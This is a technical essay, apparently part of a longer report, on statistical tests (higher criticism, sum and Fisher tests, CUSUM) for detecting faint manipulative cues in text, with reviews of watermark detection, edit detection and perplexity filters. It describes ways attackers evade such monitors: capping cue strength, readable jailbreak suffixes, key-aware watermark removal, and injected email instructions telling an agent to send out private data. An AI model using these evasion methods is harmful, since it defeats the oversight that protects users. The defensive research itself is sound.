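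Donoho and Jin showed that the largest-score test has its own boundary, *r* = (1 − √(1−β))², for β from ½ to 1. This boundary matches that of the best possible test when β is at least ¾. Below ¾, the largest-score test needs stronger cues. The table gives the strength each cue needs for detection among 10,000 scores. The boundary columns use the limiting formulas, and the last two columns come from direct calculation at a 1% false-positive rate.

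| Number of cues | β | Boundary, best test | Boundary, largest score | Largest score, 75% recall | Sum test, 75% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.1 | – | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| about 6 | 0.8 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 3.9 | 50 |

The boundary strengths are only rough guides, because they describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, and 10,000 scores is far from that. Forty cues of strength 1.58 are on the boundary for the largest-score test, but at this length the test would catch only about 4% of such texts. The boundary for the best possible test is forty cues of strength 1.36, which raise the count of high scores by at most about 0.6 times the noise, whatever the cut-off.

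Even enormous samples may be too small to reveal signals that are detectable in theory. Donoho and Jin worked out a case with β = ½ and *r* = 0.05, which is inside the detectable region because the boundary there is 0. At a cut-off of twice the shift, the expected excess was 1.64 times the noise with a million scores and 2.29 times with ten billion, still below the alarm level of 2.50 that the limiting theory gives for ten billion scores. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, likewise found that the limiting theory sets in too slowly to explain differences between tests for samples of up to a million.

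### Fisher's method and higher criticism

Two other tests use more of the scores than the largest-score test does, while giving extra weight to the extreme ones. Fisher's method, long used to combine the results of separate studies, adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

$$F=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

On innocent text, *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, so each p-value contributes 2 on average. A p-value of 0.0001 contributes 18.4. This extra weight on small p-values makes little difference when cues are common. With 1,000 cues of 0.3 among 10,000 scores, Fisher's method and the sum test both give a *z* of almost exactly 3. With 40 cues of 1.36, Fisher's method gives 0.74 and the sum test gives 0.54, both too low to be useful. Donoho and Jin proved that, as *n* grows, Fisher's method fails whenever β is above ½ and the cues are no stronger than √(2 log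 *n*).

Higher criticism instead tests a whole set of results at once. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students in 1976 about a young psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have given 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed subtracting the expected 5% from the share of p-values below 0.05, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of that share. The psychologist's results score about −0.4, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would indicate that the results were not all due to chance.

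Tukey's version works at one cut-off, and the most informative cut-off depends on the strength of the cues, which a monitor doesn't know. Donoho and Jin therefore made the comparison at every cut-off and kept the largest result. With the p-values sorted from smallest, *p*₍₁₎, to largest, *p*₍ₙ₎, the statistic is

$$HC=\max_{1\le i\le n/2}\ \frac{i-n\,p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{n\,p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

Here *i* is the number of p-values at or below the cut-off, and *np*₍ᵢ₎ is the number expected by chance.

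Suppose a text has ten scores with p-values of 0.009, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.11, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.93. The maximum is taken over the five smallest p-values.

| Cut-off (p-value) | Expected share at or below it | Observed share | Standardised excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.9% | 10% | 3.05 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 20% | 4.07 |
| 0.03 | 3% | 30% | 5.01 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 5.08 |
| 0.11 | 11% | 50% | 3.94 |

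Higher criticism is 5.08, reached at the cut-off of 0.05, because four of the ten p-values are at or below it and chance alone would put an average of 0.5 there. Ten p-values from innocent text would score this high slightly less than 5% of the time, so a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would narrowly flag the text. The largest-score test wouldn't flag it, because the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.005. The sum test gives stronger evidence, with a *z* of 2.25 and a p-value of 0.012, and so does Fisher's method, with a total of 39.9 against an expected 20 and a p-value of about 0.005. These two tests do well here because they add up evidence across scores, and half of the ten scores look slightly raised.

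Donoho and Jin's main result is that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary without being given the number of cues or their strength. Over the range from ½ to 1, it therefore does as well in the limit as a likelihood ratio test that is given both. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that the same holds in the dense case.

### Choosing between the tests

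In the limiting theory, which test to use depends on the number of cues among the *n* scores. With more than √*n* cues, the sum test is as good as any. Between *n*^¼ and √*n*, higher criticism beats both the sum test and the largest-score test. With fewer than *n*^¼, the largest-score test does as well as higher criticism. For 10,000 scores, the dividing lines are 100 and 10 cues. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) found the same divisions in regression, when testing whether any of many variables affects an outcome.

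At realistic lengths, higher criticism has a weakness that this scheme hides. On innocent text, the first term of the maximum depends only on the smallest p-value, and it exceeds a large value *t* with probability of about 1/*t*², so an innocent text can get a very high score by chance. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations in which the threshold for 1,000 scores was 4.77 at a false-positive rate of 5%, but 10.08 at 1% and 30.27 at 0.1%. An input monitor that checks millions of texts needs a very low false-positive rate. Donoho and Jin often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/*n*, which lowers the thresholds to 3.17, 3.95 and 5.03 at the same three rates, but the test may then miss a text with only one or two strong cues.

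Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, measured how much these choices matter. They also tested the Berk–Jones statistic, which uses a likelihood ratio at each cut-off instead of higher criticism's standardised excess. The false-positive rate was 1% throughout. With 5,000 scores and about 400 cues of strength 1, the original higher criticism caught 5% of cases, the version without the smallest p-values caught 74%, and Berk–Jones caught 81%. With 1,000 scores and about 5 cues of strength 4, the original caught 85%, the version without the smallest p-values 43%, and Berk–Jones 81%. All of these tests have the same detection boundary. Walther also found that higher criticism performs better than Berk–Jones when β is above about 0.75 and worse when it is below.

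In the case with 400 faint cues of strength 1, *z* is 5.7, and a plain sum test that used the direction of the cues would catch over 99%. Li and Siegmund's tests didn't use the direction, which explains some of the gap. But a monitor's designers have little reason to prefer higher criticism if they expect hundreds of faint cues that all push the same way. Higher criticism is more useful when the attacker has a few dozen moderately strong cues.

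Running two simple tests side by side can also cover both ends. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, found that combining the largest-score test with a test on the sum of squares gave high power at every level of rarity. If the cues share a direction, the plain sum can replace the sum of squares. Giving each test a false-positive rate of 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%, and the sum test alone still catches 66% of texts with 1,000 cues of strength 0.3. Newer methods for combining p-values don't obviously improve on this for faint cues. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) examined one that works as a smoothed version of the largest-score test. With 50,000 scores, it did only marginally better than the largest-score test on one kind of dense signal and no better on another.

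Whichever test a monitor uses, it may be able to tell that a text contains cues without being able to find them. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes a series of boundaries for rare signals: detecting that some signal exists takes the least strength, reliably picking out some of the signals takes more, and separating nearly all of them from the noise takes the most. In the dense example, with 1,000 cues of strength 0.3 among 10,000 scores, about 250 scores are above 2, and only about 45 of those are cues. A reviewer who read the highest-scoring parts of a flagged text would mostly be reading innocent material.

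### Beyond the bell curve

Real scores needn't follow a normal distribution, and real cues needn't all have the same strength. Cai and Wu worked out the boundary for much more general cases, and found that it depends on how the likelihood ratio behaves among rare scores. Keep the normal distribution for innocent scores for now, with density φ, and let the scores of cues have any density *gₙ*. Suppose that for large *n*

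$$\log\frac{g_n\!\left(u\sqrt{2\log n}\right)}{\varphi\!\left(u\sqrt{2\log n}\right)}\approx\alpha(u)\log n.$$

The function α(*u*) gives the weight of evidence, for or against a cue, in a single score of *u*√(2 log *n*). If α is positive somewhere, tests can detect the attack in the limit when β is below

$$\beta^*=\frac12+\max\!\left(0,\ \sup_u\left\{\alpha(u)-u^2+\frac{\min(u^2,1)}{2}\right\}\right),$$

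and no test can when β is above it. The term −*u*² accounts for how rare such scores are on innocent text, and the last term for how little noise there is among them. For cues of equal strength, α(*u*) is 2*u*√*r* − *r*. When *r* is below ¼, the expression in braces is then largest at *u* = 2√*r*, which is again twice the shift, and β* comes out as ½ + *r*, the first half of the original boundary.

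When innocent scores aren't normal, Cai and Wu evaluate the likelihood ratio at the score that only a share *n*^(−s) of innocent units exceed, for each value of *s*, and a similar formula gives the boundary. For normal innocent scores, they also proved that higher criticism reaches the boundary for a wide range of cue distributions, even when the distribution is unknown. *Unification of Rare and Weak Detection Models using Moderate Deviations Analysis* (2021) extends the result, for both higher criticism and Berk–Jones, to a broad class of models stated in terms of p-values.

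The shape of the distribution of innocent scores matters most when cues are rare. Arias-Castro and Wang give the detection boundary for scores with a double-exponential distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under the bell curve. Among 10,000 such scores, about 6 cues would each need a strength of 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.37 under the bell curve. With 40 cues, the required strength is 1.3 instead of 1.36, which is almost the same. The shape matters even less in the dense case, because a sum over thousands of units is close to normal whatever the shape of the individual scores, provided their variance is finite.

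Cai and Wu show that when cues are rare and their strengths vary up to some maximum, the detection boundary is the same as if every cue had the maximum strength. In the limit, only the strongest cues affect whether a test succeeds, so an attacker with a few dozen cues has good reason to cap the strength of each. When cues are common, the sum test depends only on their average strength, so capping helps the attacker only if it lowers the average.

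Li and Fithian argue that the largest-score test's poor reputation comes from the assumption that all signals are equally strong. If strengths vary according to a normal distribution, or one with heavier tails, the test is optimal for every β above ½, because a few signals will be strong enough to stand out. That is a reasonable assumption about genes or diseases, but a poor one about an attacker who tests each cue and discards any that look suspicious. Equal strength, though an artificial assumption in most sciences, may therefore suit this problem better.

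### What the calculations assume

The figures in this theory hold for independent scores with a known null distribution, and ordinary text meets neither condition exactly. Li and Fithian point out that even very slight correlations between scores can push the false-positive rate of higher criticism far above its nominal level, whereas the largest-score test is fairly robust to them. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, describes the null distribution of higher criticism for correlated or non-normal scores as "largely an open question" and derives it for some cases, including scores whose correlation fades with distance.

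A monitor can work without knowing the full null distribution. Arias-Castro and Wang designed a test that assumes only that innocent scores are symmetric about zero. It sorts the scores by absolute size and checks whether positive ones are over-represented among the largest. For normal scores it has the same detection boundary as higher criticism, although its performance drops more when the sample is small. The monitor must still set zero correctly, which in the kettle file requires knowing how far honest reviews would favour kettle A.

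The score must also respond to the cues. If it doesn't, more text won't help. For example, a count of spelling mistakes has a *d* of 0 on the kettle file, so *z* is 0 however long the file is. In an attack, the strength of a cue depends on both the score and the cue, although the theory treats it as fixed. An attacker who knows the score can look for cues that influence the model while barely changing the score.

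## Do tests for rare, weak signals work on real text?

Statisticians have used higher criticism and related tests on real text to attribute disputed writing, look for human edits in machine-written articles, and search edited text for watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that some language models leave in their output. These problems resemble faint-cue manipulation because the evidence consists of many small deviations in unknown places. But the tests succeeded under good conditions, and nobody in these studies was trying to influence a model, so the results don't show how many attacks a monitor would catch.

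### Disputed authorship

Writers differ in how often they use ordinary words, but usually no single word settles who wrote a text. Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, therefore tested every word separately and combined the p-values by higher criticism. Suppose a word *w* appears *n_w* times in two texts taken together, and *x_w* of those are in the first text. If both texts came from the same source, each occurrence would fall in the first text with a probability *p_w* equal to that text's share of all the other words. The word's p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

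$$\pi_w=\Pr\left(|B-n_wp_w|\ \ge\ |x_w-n_wp_w|\right),\qquad B\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_w,p_w).$$

In the kettle file, suppose the complaints about A and B are equally long, and "a bit" appears 12 times in those about A and 4 times in those about B. The p-value is 0.077, which is weak evidence on its own but can count towards a total.

Kipnis's version of higher criticism divides by a standard deviation based on the observed share of small p-values rather than the expected share. With a large vocabulary, this limits the score from *k* tiny p-values to about √*k*. One striking word can raise the score to at most about 1, while a hundred can raise it to about 10, so the test responds to many differences but largely ignores a single large one.

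Real word counts don't follow the binomial model closely, because words cluster by topic. Kipnis therefore built each author's null distribution by scoring every known document against the rest of that author's documents. A disputed document that ranks high among these scores probably has a different author. The ranking needs no theory of language, but its precision depends on the number of known documents. With 14 known papers by James Madison, it can't show that a score is rarer than about one in 15.

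The method did well on an old test case, the Federalist Papers, which are essays from 1787 and 1788. It assigned all 12 essays disputed between Madison and Alexander Hamilton to Madison, as had a 1963 study that started from a hand-picked list of 176 words. On 11,669 literary works, averaging 74,000 words each, by 488 authors, it was more accurate than four standard measures of similarity. On texts of 600 to 1,000 words from a 2018 competition, with seven known texts per author, its accuracy was 75% with 5 candidate authors, 77.5% with 10, 50% with 15 and 43% with 20. Guessing would give 20% with 5 candidates and 5% with 20.

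Kipnis also checked whether the test was responding to topic rather than style. The words with the smallest p-values tended to be ones an author used at a steady rate across documents, whereas the rate of topic words varies. This suggests that a monitor could detect a consistent habit of wording even when the subject changes. However, attribution only requires finding the closest of several candidates, so a topic that raises every candidate's score may not change their order. A monitor has to decide whether a single score is too high, so the same rise could cause a false alarm.

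Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) faced that harder decision in *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis*. They examined 50 chapters of the Hebrew Bible that scholars assign to three groups of writers. They modelled the distribution of scores among each group's own chapters and rejected a new chapter's membership if its p-value was 0.05 or less, so a chapter could belong to none of the groups. They report high accuracy, and the test reproduced the scholarly consensus that two of the groups are much closer to each other than to the third. They replaced proper names with a code, since names reflect content more than authorship, and left out passages of only a few verses. When the test didn't reject a chapter, they treated its membership as undecided, because a short text may hold too little evidence.

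In all these comparisons, the reference text is only a sample of how someone writes. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, studied how this affects detection, using theory and simulations with 100,000 categories. For words that are common in both texts, the boundary value of *r* doubles, so each difference must be about 41% larger than if the true frequencies were known. This is because both counts are noisy, and their difference has twice the variance of either. The increase disappears when the reference is much longer than the text being tested.

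Detection suffers more from the lack of known word frequencies when the words are rare. If the frequencies are known, a few appearances of a word that should almost never appear stand out, and in the limit higher criticism detects differences of any strength *r* above zero. If the monitor can only compare the text with another sample of the same size, higher criticism again fails below a threshold value of *r*.

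### Human edits in machine-written articles

Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, came closer to an input monitor by scoring sentences instead of counting words. They assumed that a known language model wrote an article and tested whether someone else had changed a few of its sentences. The test treats the model's own output as innocent text and human writing as the signal.

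The test first computed each sentence's log-perplexity with a small open model (GPT-2 or Phi-2). Human sentences tend to score higher than the generator's. It then compared the sentence with a collection of the generator's sentences of the same length, and the p-value was the share that scored at least as high. The lengths had to match because later tokens are easier to predict, which gives long sentences lower perplexity on average. Without this matching, an ordinary short sentence could look like an edit. The test skipped sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, for which the score was useless, and used only the first 50 tokens of very long ones. It then combined the p-values using higher criticism.

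To measure power, they inserted human sentences into machine-written encyclopedia introductions, news articles and scientific abstracts on the same subjects. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had what they call non-trivial power with as few as 10% of sentences changed in 50-sentence articles, meaning it caught more edited articles than the 5% expected by chance. Power rose with the number of sentences and the share of edits. Five edits among 50 sentences is within the range where the limiting theory favours higher criticism (about 2.7 to 7.1 edits), but that theory describes what happens as the number of sentences grows very large, and 50 is very small by that standard.

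A second experiment used encyclopedia-style articles generated by GPT-3.5, averaging about 180 sentences, with real Wikipedia sentences inserted under matching section headings. Higher criticism was more accurate in every configuration than a test based on the smallest p-value alone. It also beat a classifier trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole article. An embedding represents about 180 sentences at once, so a few inserted ones may hardly change it. Classifiers trained on word frequencies failed completely. But accuracy differed by topic far more than chance would explain, even though the same model generated all the articles.

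The most realistic test used 18 biographies of writers, generated by GPT-3.5 and each 51 to 80 sentences long, in which a human editor had changed 10% to 29% of the sentences. The table shows how many results were significant at the 5% level. The AUROC, calculated from the published scores, compares every edited article with every unedited one.

| Scoring model | Edited versions flagged | Unedited versions flagged | AUROC |
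|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 0.88 |

Phi-2 found twice as many edits but also raised three false alarms, when about one would be expected at a 5% rate. Three or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only suggestive evidence that the null distribution was wrong. However, the thresholds came from simulations that assumed independent p-values, and neighbouring sentences aren't independent. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the threshold from complete unedited documents when enough are available.

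Every edited biography scored higher than its unedited version with both scoring models. A monitor couldn't make this comparison, because it sees only one version of a text. With Phi-2, the unedited biography of Georges Simenon scored higher than 10 of the 18 edited biographies.

The smallest p-value was useless on these biographies because most sentence lengths had only about a hundred reference sentences, which kept p-values at those lengths from falling much below 0.01. The Bonferroni correction multiplies that by the 60 sentences, giving about 0.6. For one extreme sentence to reach significance, the test would have needed about 1,200 reference sentences of that length. A monitor with a far lower false-positive rate would need far more, all free of manipulation.

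### Choosing the scoring model

It might seem natural to score the text with the model that generated it. Kashtan and Kipnis argue that this can be the worst choice. The average log-perplexity of text from a source *G* under a scoring model *P* is the source's own entropy, meaning its built-in unpredictability, plus the relative entropy *D*(*G*‖*P*), a measure of how badly *P* predicts that source. The entropies don't depend on the scoring model. To separate human sentences *G*₁ from the generator's sentences *G*₀, one therefore wants the largest possible value of

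$$\Delta(P)=D(G_1\|P)-D(G_0\|P).$$

If the generator does the scoring, the second term is zero and the gap is *D*(*G*₁‖*G*₀). This is small because the generator was trained to imitate human writing. Suppose it is 0.5 bits per token. Another model might predict human text worse, making the first term 0.9 bits, and predict the generator's text slightly imperfectly, making the second term 0.2 bits. Its gap would then be 0.7 bits, which separates the two sources better.

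The argument is informal, and it assumes that the generator is closer to human writing than any other candidate in a suitably shaped set of models. The best model for scoring text also depends on what the edits look like, which the defender usually doesn't know. The model that predicts text best isn't necessarily the best one for a monitor to use to tell two kinds of text apart.

### Detecting edited machine text without a watermark

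The biographies and their generator date from the GPT-3.5 era, so the detection rates are weak evidence about text from current models. Work in 2026 has moved to the reverse problem of detecting machine text that people have partly rewritten. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of text, that a detector needs more sentences as the share of passages that look human rises.

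Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, treat human writing as a whole class of null distributions, one for each kind of writer. For each writer, they take the token that the machine favours most relative to that writer, and call the logarithm of that probability ratio the writer's distance from the machine. Let *D*₀ be the distance of the nearest writer. If edits replace a share ε of the tokens, detection is impossible when

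$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ 1-e^{-D_0},$$

because suitable edits can then make the text follow that writer's distribution exactly. If the machine never favours a token by more than a factor of 1.25, for example, replacing 20% of the tokens is enough. Below the boundary, a suitable test makes almost no errors on long texts, but it requires knowledge of the class of writers and the share of edits.

They propose clipping, which limits how far any one token can pull the total score towards "human". Otherwise, a few edited tokens with extreme scores can cancel the evidence from the rest of the text, much as adding innocuous words can help spam get past a filter. With 20% of the text replaced at random and a 5% false-positive rate, clipping raised the recall of one detector, Binoculars, by 27 percentage points. For another detector, the median gain was 8.3 points in controlled tests and between 2.1 and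 4.3 points on a broader benchmark. The benchmark gains came from clipping tuned to the amount or type of modification, which a monitor wouldn't know in advance.

### Watermarks thinned by editing

These tests have their best conditions in watermark detection, because the designer of the watermark also designs the score. In the Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a pseudorandom number *U_w* between 0 and 1 for every candidate next token *w*. The model picks the token with the largest value of (log *U_w*) / *P_w*, where *P_w* is the token's usual probability. Averaged over the random numbers, each token still appears with its usual probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have numbers close to 1. Anyone with the key can recompute these numbers. If the writer didn't have the key, the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the text's topic or style.

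Editing breaks the link between a token and its number. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on detection in 400-token texts from a small model, at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall fell from 87.8% to 64.7% when synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, and to 30.2% when an editor with the key replaced the 5% with the strongest signal.

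Their remedy, a truncated goodness-of-fit test, compares the share of p-values below each cut-off with the share expected by chance, and ignores the very smallest p-values. One version of it is higher criticism. To see when it beats a sum test, let ε be the share of tokens that still carry the watermark, and Δ the probability that the next token isn't the likeliest one. When Δ is small, the watermark shows mainly in the unlikely tokens, which the model picks only if their numbers are very close to 1. The evidence therefore lies among p-values below about Δ. Chance puts about *n*Δ p-values there, with random variation of about √(*n*Δ), and the watermark adds about ε*n*Δ more. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the ratios of signal to noise are

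$$\text{goodness of fit: } \varepsilon\sqrt{n\Delta},\qquad \text{sum test: } \varepsilon\Delta\sqrt{n}.$$

The sum test does worse because it compares the same excess with the variation in all *n* scores. Li and colleagues prove that each test succeeds in the limit if its ratio grows with *n* and fails if the ratio shrinks. They also prove that no test using these scores has a better boundary than the goodness-of-fit test. With 10,000 tokens and a Δ of 0.025, the goodness-of-fit test needs about 6% of tokens to survive, and the sum test needs about 40%. Below about 1%, no test works, however unpredictable the text is.

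The earlier advice to use a sum test when cues are common assumed that each cue shifts a score by a small, steady amount. The watermark instead leaves most scores almost unchanged and makes a few extreme, so the sum test does worse here even though the cues are common (6% of 10,000 tokens is 600, well above the square root of 10,000, which is 100). A monitor's designers would need to know which pattern faint cues produce.

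In experiments, the advantage of truncated tests over sum tests depended on how predictable the text was. At a temperature of 0.1, where a model chooses its most likely token almost every time, the best truncated test detected about 70% of 400-token texts, while the sum tests detected about 40%. At 0.7, the two approaches performed about equally. When the experimenters increased random edits until detection failed, the best truncated test tolerated only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points more editing than the best sum test. On 5,000 human-written texts, false positive rates were 0.6% to 1.4%, close to the 1% target.

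### Comparing goodness-of-fit tests

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such tests on three watermarks and three language models. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts missed at a temperature of 0.3 and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The chi-squared test sorts the scores into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count.

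| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum test | Truncated test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 21.8 |
| Inverse transform | 400 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| SynthID | 200 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
| SynthID | 400 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 10.4 |

No test was best in every setting. The truncated test beat the sum tests only on the longer texts. The chi-squared test seems the best here, but it was unreliable on edited text. When 20% of the words were deleted from texts with the inverse-transform watermark, the chi-squared test missed 14.5% of the texts, while the best sum test missed 1.6%.

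Part of the gain at low temperature came from repetition rather than the watermark's intended signal. Models set to be predictable repeat themselves, and repeated passages produce repeated scores, which distort the distribution in a way that goodness-of-fit tests can detect. When He and colleagues removed the repeated scores, these tests did slightly worse, performing about as well as the sum tests. Repetition helps detection when only watermarked text is repetitive, but a monitor of ordinary traffic also receives forms, logs and legal boilerplate, whose repetition could trigger false alarms.

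Another experiment simulated an editor who knew the key and overwrote the half of the scores with the strongest signal. On SynthID, Google's watermark, the best sum test then missed 94.5% of texts and the truncated test missed 83.8%, but Kuiper's test, which checks for both too many and too few scores in any range, missed only 0.1%. Kuiper's test probably succeeded because removing so many high scores leaves an abnormal gap. An attacker who discards every suspicious-looking cue might leave a similar gap, but only if the cues make up much of the text.

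The best choice of test depends on the signal. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) studied a new watermark that preserves more of the model's randomness. In its basic setting, a plain sum test detects the watermark whenever any test can, in the limit of long text. In another setting, where one parameter of the scheme grows with text length, the sum test again misses detectable cases. Even where the sum test succeeds, its miss rate falls more slowly with length than the best test's.

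Knowing which positions are likely to carry the signal can matter more than the choice of test. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) describes a detector that uses a rough copy of the language model to give more weight to positions where the next token was hard to predict. In one worked example, this reduces the length of text needed to roughly its square root. The weights depend only on earlier tokens, so they don't disturb the null distribution. Locating the surviving signals is a separate problem with its own limits, which *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies.

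### What a monitor of open traffic lacks

In all three applications, the researchers had a baseline for text without the signal. The watermark's key fixes the null distribution by design, the generator can supply any number of unedited sentences, and an author's known works provide a small reference sample. Open traffic has no single baseline because it mixes reviews, contracts, computer code and private messages from people who write differently. Even with one generator, the accuracy of edit detection varied by topic. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, reports that the conditions under which people produce a text confound detectors of machine writing.

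An operator can do better on a narrow channel, such as one where AI agents exchange reports written by a known model. The operator can collect unaltered reports and test whether someone has altered a new one, which is nearly the problem Kashtan and Kipnis studied. Their 5% false-positive rate would still be too high for heavy use, since it means 50,000 false alarms per million unaltered reports.

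The researchers also had evidence that their scores respond to the signal. Watermarking gives tokens high numbers by design, and in labelled examples, human sentences had higher perplexity than the generator's. No comparable evidence exists for faint cues. If an attacker had the same generator write the tilted sentences, their perplexity could match that of the reference sentences, and the edit test might miss the tilt.

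The kettle file allows one comparison that needs no outside reference. The shopper's question shows that the choice is between A and B, so a monitor that reads it could compare the wording of complaints about A with that of complaints about B, as Kipnis compared two authors. The reviewers, the shop and the type of product would be the same on both sides. But the two samples would be small and about equal in size, so the penalty that Donoho and Kipnis calculated would apply in full, and most words would appear only a few times. Honest complaints would also differ if one kettle is slow and the other leaks. And word counts can't reveal how the compiler ordered the reviews, because moving a review to the front of the file doesn't change the counts.

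## What do filters for improbable text and running-total monitors catch?

Kashtan and Kipnis used perplexity to find edited sentences in articles from a known generator. Filters that apply perplexity to open traffic date from 2023. That year, a newly published search method could find strings of tokens that got chatbots to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Researchers call a prompt a jailbreak if it gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. The search ignored readability, so most of the strings were gibberish.

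### Machine-made gibberish

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used this search to produce 1,407 attack prompts and computed their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some in which the search had left its placeholder text unchanged. They also scored 79 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexity similar to that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections.

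Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These prompts included single words, short phrases, computer code, mathematics, misspelled English and text in other languages. A threshold on perplexity alone therefore either raises many false alarms or misses attacks. Alon and Kamfonas got better results from a small classifier that used both perplexity and length. It worked because the attacks were long, each consisting of a whole request plus a suffix, while most of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short.

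On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Its published scores imply one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.

Jain and colleagues had similar success with two filters, one that checks the whole text and one that checks ten-token windows. Across five models, at most 1% of the machine-made attacks passed the whole-text filter, and none passed the windowed filter. However, the whole-text filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting that many innocent requests untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead.

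They also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for suffixes that were both effective and probable. With a moderate weight on probability, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-text filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the attack then worked about as rarely as a harmful request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from twenty tokens to ten raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Even so, attackers at that time had to make an attack much less effective to make it look normal. Later search methods, such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, produce readable suffixes that still work.

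### Attacks in readable language

A test at Google DeepMind shows how much the filters depend on the attack text being unreadable. For *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in emails and calendar entries that an AI agent would retrieve. The instructions told the agent to send the user's private information to the attacker. One automated attack, Beam Search, added a string of random-looking tokens, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, wrote their instructions in natural language.

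With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary emails, the perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model, even though those were explicit commands that a human reader would notice far more easily than a slanted kettle review.

Shi and colleagues then tried the filter on Gemini 2.0, again at a 1% false-positive rate, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also reran the Beam Search attack with the filter in place so that the search could adapt to it. The adapted attack succeeded on 68% of test prompts, compared with 98.6% with no defence. So by 2025 a filter no longer reliably stopped even the kind of attack it suited best.

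The choice of window also affects detection. In one comparison, the filter caught 90.5% of unreadable attacks with 20-token windows, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But Shi and colleagues doubt that a single window length and threshold would suit every kind of text, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

### Keeping a running total

A whole-text average can hide a short attack in a long prompt, and a short window can miss a shift that is slight but lasts for many tokens. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", doesn't require a fixed window. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for continuous inspection, where the inspector wants to know soon after a process has changed. A monitor using it keeps a running total of evidence, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold *h*:

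$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0.$$

*Zₜ* is the score of the *t*th token, sentence or message, measured in standard deviations from the average for innocent text. Subtracting the allowance *k* at every step keeps small chance excesses from building up. For example, let *k* be 0.5 and *h* be 2.

| Step | Score | Previous total + score − 0.5 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
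| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 (alarm) |

No single score reaches 2, but the total does at step 5. The total was last at zero after step 1, so the monitor estimates that the change began at step 2. A real monitor would need a higher threshold, because the total for innocent text would often reach 2 by chance.

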